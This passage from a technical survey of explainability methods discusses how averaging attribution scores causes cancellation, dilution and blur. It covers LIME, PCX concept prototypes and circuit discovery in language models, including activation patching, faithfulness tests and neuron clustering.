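*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found a related problem when comparing four algorithms for dividing images into small patches. The areas that LIME identified as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm, and so did their agreement with areas that a person had marked. The effect may be larger in LIME than in Hinns and Martens's tables, because LIME hides whole patches to compute its scores, while the tables only summarise a finished map.

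Relevance pooling is a simpler way to combine scores. It adds up the impacts of a group of features $I$ over a group of samples $G$:

$$R_{I,G} = \sum_{n \in G} \sum_{i \in I} a_i^{(n)}$$

If the groups don't overlap and together contain every feature, their totals still account for the whole output. Pooling can remove dilution when features replace one another. In the six-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 together have an impact of 0.9 in every packet, so their pooled mean is also 0.9, but it doesn't show which of the three the model used. Pooling features 1 and 4 instead would create a new cancellation, because their impacts add up to zero in mode A.

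The values in Hinns and Martens's tables do not add up to the total impact, because they are divided by area and the parts can overlap. Suppose a head of 1,000 pixels has a total impact of 0.5, of which 0.1 falls on eyes that cover 50 pixels. Per pixel, the eyes score four times as high as the head, although the head contributes five times as much in total. Both comparisons are useful, so it helps to report each part's share of relevance next to its share of area. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports both shares for the animals' heads in 200 pet photographs, and counts how many of the network's internal channels carry half of the evidence from the head.

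### Describing each sample by the network's own concepts

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, treat each feature map of an image network, also called a channel, as a concept and describe every sample by how much each concept contributed to the prediction. Nobody has to list the concepts beforehand. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), runs LRP backwards only as far as a chosen layer. It then adds up the relevance of each channel over all positions:

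$$\nu_c = \sum_{x,y} R_c(x,y)$$

A photograph becomes a list of perhaps 512 numbers. To find out what a channel responds to, an analyst looks at the training images in which it had the most relevance and at heatmaps for that channel alone.

PCX then fits a mixture of bell curves to the lists of all training samples in a class:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_k \lambda_k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

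The weight $\lambda_k$ is the share of the class in group $k$, $\mu_k$ is the group's mean and $\Sigma_k$ is its covariance matrix. Each mean is a prototype, like a mode map with concepts in place of pixels. Because a mean need not match any real sample, Dreyer and colleagues show the training image closest to it. The difference $\nu - \mu_k$ shows which concepts a new sample uses more or less than its group usually does. For example, one flamingo photograph was closest to a prototype of flamingos standing in water, but had more relevance on water and less on red than the prototype did.

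When Dreyer and colleagues used one prototype for the class "carton", the most relevant concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. A cluster of training images far from this prototype showed cats sitting in cartons, and features of the cats raised the carton score. With more prototypes, these images got one of their own. A single average would have shown the watermark but not the cats. Replacing the cats in such photographs would test more directly whether the network relies on them.

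Other prototypes revealed mistakes in the data, such as buses labelled "passenger car", which means a railway carriage in this dataset. These groups exist because the samples differ, and the network may process all of them in the same way.

To test whether PCX can recover known groups, Dreyer and colleagues mixed samples from eight related animal classes, fitted eight prototypes, and assigned new samples to them. With LRP relevance, the score for correct assignment was between 56% and 71%, depending on the network. With the channels' average activations instead, it was between 25% and 42%, while guessing would give 12.5%.

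The comparison may favour relevance, though, because LRP explains the score of a particular class. Its results can therefore carry information about which class that was, while activations are the same whichever class is explained. Relevance would not have this advantage in separating different strategies within one class, which is what an analyst of an averaged map needs to do.

Dreyer and colleagues also switched off the concepts most relevant to the nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell. Using more prototypes did not make this fall significantly larger, although it improved the assignment of samples. It also made the prototypes less stable when refitted on different parts of the data.

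The fitted mixture can also identify unusual inputs. For networks trained on photographs of birds, PCX separated birds from unrelated images with an average score of 98.0, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. The best of three established methods reached 92.0. For networks trained on two more general collections, one of those methods did slightly better than PCX. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends PCX to networks that mark regions or draw boxes around objects, and also uses the distance to the nearest prototype to flag unusual predictions.

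Rare modes are also a problem for PCX. The formula for the bell curve requires inverting the covariance matrix. For 512 channels, a full matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and inverting it requires at least 513 samples. A group of 20 photographs is far too small unless the analyst simplifies the matrix. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few samples and that the analyst still has to choose the number of prototypes.

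Adding up each channel's relevance over all positions removes blur, but it also discards where the relevance was. A network that uses the sky above an aeroplane and one that uses a blue strip below it could get the same list of concepts. Positive and negative relevance at different places in the same channel can also cancel. Heatmaps for single channels recover the positions, but only for one sample at a time.

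The method also assumes that a channel stands for one thing. If the same channel responds to cat fur and to carpets, photographs of either can end up in one group, and their prototype will look like a single strategy. Dreyer and colleagues used single channels for simplicity. PCX also works with combinations of channels, but it is not yet known how to choose combinations that people can interpret.

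## Attribution scores averaged over prompts in language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Researchers often study how it does this by scoring the model's internal components instead of its inputs. These are usually attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections (edges) between them, that is enough to produce a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers.

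Averaging an attention head's attribution scores over prompts can cause cancellation and dilution. Because a given head is the same part of the model in every prompt, averaging doesn't cause blur unless the scores are also kept separate for each token position.

### Scoring components by patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that should have different answers, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". While the model processes the first prompt, the researcher replaces one component's output with its output on the second prompt and measures how the answer changes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) writes this effect, and a faster approximation to it, as

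$$\Delta_i = F(v_i) - F(0), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0)$$

$F(t)$ measures the model's preference for the right answer when each component $i$ is moved a fraction $t_i$ of the way to its output on the second prompt. The vector $v_i$ moves component $i$ all the way and leaves the others unchanged. Computing the exact effect $\Delta_i$ requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching assumes the preference changes linearly, so it can compute $g_i$ for all components in one backward pass.

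That assumption can fail badly for a few components. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, four components accounted for 80% of the error. The errors were systematic, so averaging over more prompts would not remove them. A common variant, EAP-IG, reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

### Two prompts with the same answer

The prompts "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and "After Tom and Ann sat down, Tom passed the salt to" both have the answer "Ann", but she is named first in one and second in the other. The scores below are invented. A positive score means that the head supports the right answer.

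| Head | Ann named first | Ann named second | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, favours the second name | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Q, active only if the answer is second | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R, favours the name that occurs once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S, noise | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The signed mean makes head P look as irrelevant as the noise, although no head has a larger effect on either prompt. The mean absolute value ranks P first but, as in the packet example, it hides the change of sign and still dilutes Q. It also gives the noise a positive score.

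The signed mean still describes average performance correctly. If the scores are exact, disabling P leaves the average preference for the right answer unchanged.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, average signed scores in this way. They gave 13 models 2,000 sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they averaged each MLP unit's scores over the problems and kept the top 1% of units as the circuit. The Jaccard index (shared units divided by all units in either circuit) between the digit circuit and the word circuits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. This means the English and digit circuits shared about a quarter of their units.

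These averages hide differences between individual problems. Within a format, models more often solved the problems on which the digit circuit's units had higher scores. In English, this correlation was significant for 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38. The typical model solved only 36% of the English problems, so the English average probably combines many problems on which the model hardly used the digit circuit with fewer on which it did. Averaging could therefore have diluted the circuit's scores and caused some of the low overlap. Averaging the solved problems separately could test this.

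### A working circuit can mix two mechanisms

Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure the result as faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with the rest of the model disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit disabled too. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

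One experiment mixed prompts from two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles differently, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then names the object in a given box. The experiment averaged each edge's score over the prompts and kept the top 5% of edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
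|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works for both tasks because it contains parts of two mechanisms, not because the tasks share one. Of its edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit can contain two mechanisms without breaking either, so high faithfulness doesn't reveal that they are mixed. Rai and colleagues add that a mechanism used by only a few prompts may be recovered only in part, as one would expect from dilution.

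Mixing can also happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names, and tested whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

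The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because the mechanism for a harder variant may include the one for an easier variant.

### Different circuits that work alike

Circuits can also differ when the mechanism is the same. If a model has several routes to an answer, a search may keep different routes on different sets of prompts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers built four sets of prompts from words in different frequency bands, from rare to common, and a control set that mixed all four. They extracted three circuits per set from each of five Pythia models (a family of openly published language models),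 75 in total.

The search method ACDC removes an edge if replacing its signal hardly changes the model's output. It measures the size of the change but not its sign, so opposite effects on different prompts can't cancel.

Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five sets and added the edges found in only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the set the added edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other sets was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the original set. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least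 99% of circuit performance.

They also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activation at least 94% of the time, so the bands probably use the same internal code.

To check that their tests could detect a difference where one existed, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, they first confirmed by disabling components that the rules depended on different parts, and the tests then detected the difference. The tests could miss an advantage smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, and did not examine differences inside a component.

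Overlap alone doesn't show whether there is one mechanism or several. In Rai and colleagues' study, the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed on each other's prompts had a median overlap of 0.45, which is higher than the 0.385 between interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model. The models and search methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show why circuits have to be tested on each other's prompts.

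The two studies are compatible. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth object in a list may require a step that finding the first does not. Averaging over prompts is safer when they all require the same steps, and a researcher usually doesn't know in advance whether they do.

### One circuit per prompt

Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt avoids averaging. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this by looking for the signals that make an attention head focus on a particular token. A signal is what one earlier component writes in one direction that the head can read. The method removes the strongest signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the search on the components that sent them.

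They applied it to prompts like those about Ann and Tom and clustered the circuits by the signals they shared. In GPT-2, the circuits split into two clean clusters, according to whether the answer was the first or second name. In a small Pythia model, they formed a larger number of smaller clusters, which depended on the prompt's wording instead.

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 copies the answer to the output in both clusters. It depends on a signal automatically described as the second item in a pair when the answer is the second name, and on more general cues about repeated structure when the answer is the first. Its combined input signals at the last token have a negative cosine similarity between the two clusters, so averaging them would cancel part of both. But a score for the whole head could be high on all the prompts, in which case neither the signed mean nor the mean absolute value would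 show this difference.

Franco and colleagues describe each cluster by its medoid, which is the circuit of a real prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from the other. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that passed a statistical test.

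### How often the same parts recur

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted how often parts recur across prompts, using five models and six tasks with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
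|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

These are the results with EAP-IG. Disabling the circuit of a different task did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own circuit (second row), so many of the recurring components seem to be needed whatever the task. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. This overlap makes the 88.6% weaker evidence that each task has one mechanism.

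The 3.9% doesn't establish that there are several mechanisms either, because the neurons could vary from prompt to prompt without forming groups. Li and Subramani didn't look for groups. They suggest that a circuit might be better described as "soft", varying with the input. Like the median, their threshold of one half hides the parts of any mechanism that fewer than half of the prompts use.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features led a language model to represent a concept, such as toxicity, in 100 prompts per concept. Features here are patterns that a second network learns to imitate the model's MLP blocks. The periphery of the resulting graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but a core of features recurred. The features that best predicted the strength of the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

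A random feature is a weak baseline. A feature that appears in very few prompts can hardly predict anything across all of them, so choosing good predictors favours common features. The core may also contain more than one mode. One of its main features for toxicity responds to insults about a person's intelligence and appears in roughly half of the prompts, while another responds to swearing and slurs. Palit and colleagues don't report whether these two features tend to occur in different prompts. If so, the core would be a list of alternative cues, like features 1, 2 and 3 in the packet example.

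### Separating the prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose clustering the prompts and finding a circuit for each cluster. For every prompt, they mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. They compress each prompt's marks to 20 numbers and then apply k-means. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, this gave seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

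The results were weaker within a task. For the seven pairs of variants where each variant's circuit had failed on the other, the clusters largely kept the variants apart. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits also worked clearly better on different variants, compared with two pairs when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic choice produced too many.

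Marking edges as present or absent discards the sign of their scores, so head P in the two-prompt example couldn't help separate the prompts. Keeping the sign would be a simple change to try.

### Pooling scores over different phrasings

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for the features that carry a particular fact. They edit the model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compare the features before and after the edit. Their software can also combine results from several phrasings of the fact. Because the same word falls at different positions in different phrasings, the software first adds up each feature's scores over all positions. It then divides the scores by the median for that phrasing.

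Next it discards every feature whose activation rises with the edit in some phrasings and falls in others. It pools the remaining scores $\Phi_i(p)$ over the $m$ phrasings with a power mean:

$$M_i = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. Friedman and Song use 1/2, which they call breadth, and 2, which they call peak. The difference is easy to see with four phrasings:

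| Scores | Breadth (ρ = 1/2) | Mean (ρ = 1) | Peak (ρ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

A feature with strength $s$ in a share $\pi$ of the prompts, and zero elsewhere, gets a score of $\pi^{1/\rho}s$. Feature 3 of the packet example has an impact of 0.9 in a fifth of the packets, so its breadth is 0.04 and its peak is 0.40. The peak reduces dilution because it ranks feature 3 above feature 5, which has a constant impact of 0.3, while the breadth makes dilution worse. A large gap between a feature's peak and breadth suggests that it matters only in some prompts.

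The discarding step is more of a problem because it removes features that change direction between prompts, which are the clearest sign of several modes. Applied to the signs of the impacts in the packet example, this rule would delete feature 4, which has the largest between-mode variance. The rule makes more sense for rephrasings of a single fact, where a change of direction may well be noise. But it becomes stricter with every added phrasing. A feature that moves in its usual direction 90% of the time, independently in each phrasing, has only a 35% chance of being kept after ten phrasings. Listing the discarded features separately, with the share of prompts in which each one rises, would keep the information. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it.

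### Grouping components by what they do

ADAG, a system that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, introduced, clusters neurons instead of prompts. For every neuron and prompt it computes how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Two neurons are similar on a prompt if they agree in both respects. With $a$ and $b$ for the two cosine similarities, after setting negative values to zero, the combined similarity is

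$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

and zero if both are zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, with a similarity of 0.9, but push the answer in different directions, with a similarity of −0.5. A plain average of the two would be 0.2, whereas ADAG gives zero. It then averages $s$ over the prompts in which both neurons occur and applies spectral clustering. Leaving out the other prompts prevents one kind of dilution, since two neurons that occur together only rarely can still count as very similar.

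Arora and colleagues tested the clustering on questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. They counted how many pairs of neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every output they compared. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of pairs did, compared with 14.4% for ordinary k-means. With 64 clusters, the figures were 0.0% and 10.3%. Keeping such neurons apart prevents their effects from cancelling when ADAG averages over a cluster.

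The count doesn't include pairs of neurons that agree on some prompts and oppose each other on the rest, and averaging the similarity can hide them. Two neurons with a similarity of 1 on half of their shared prompts and 0 on the other half have an average of 0.5, the same as two neurons that are moderately similar on every prompt. The individual similarities would distinguish the two cases. ADAG also keeps the prompts separate when it averages the neurons in a finished cluster, so an analyst can check on which prompts the cluster raised an answer's score and on which it lowered it.
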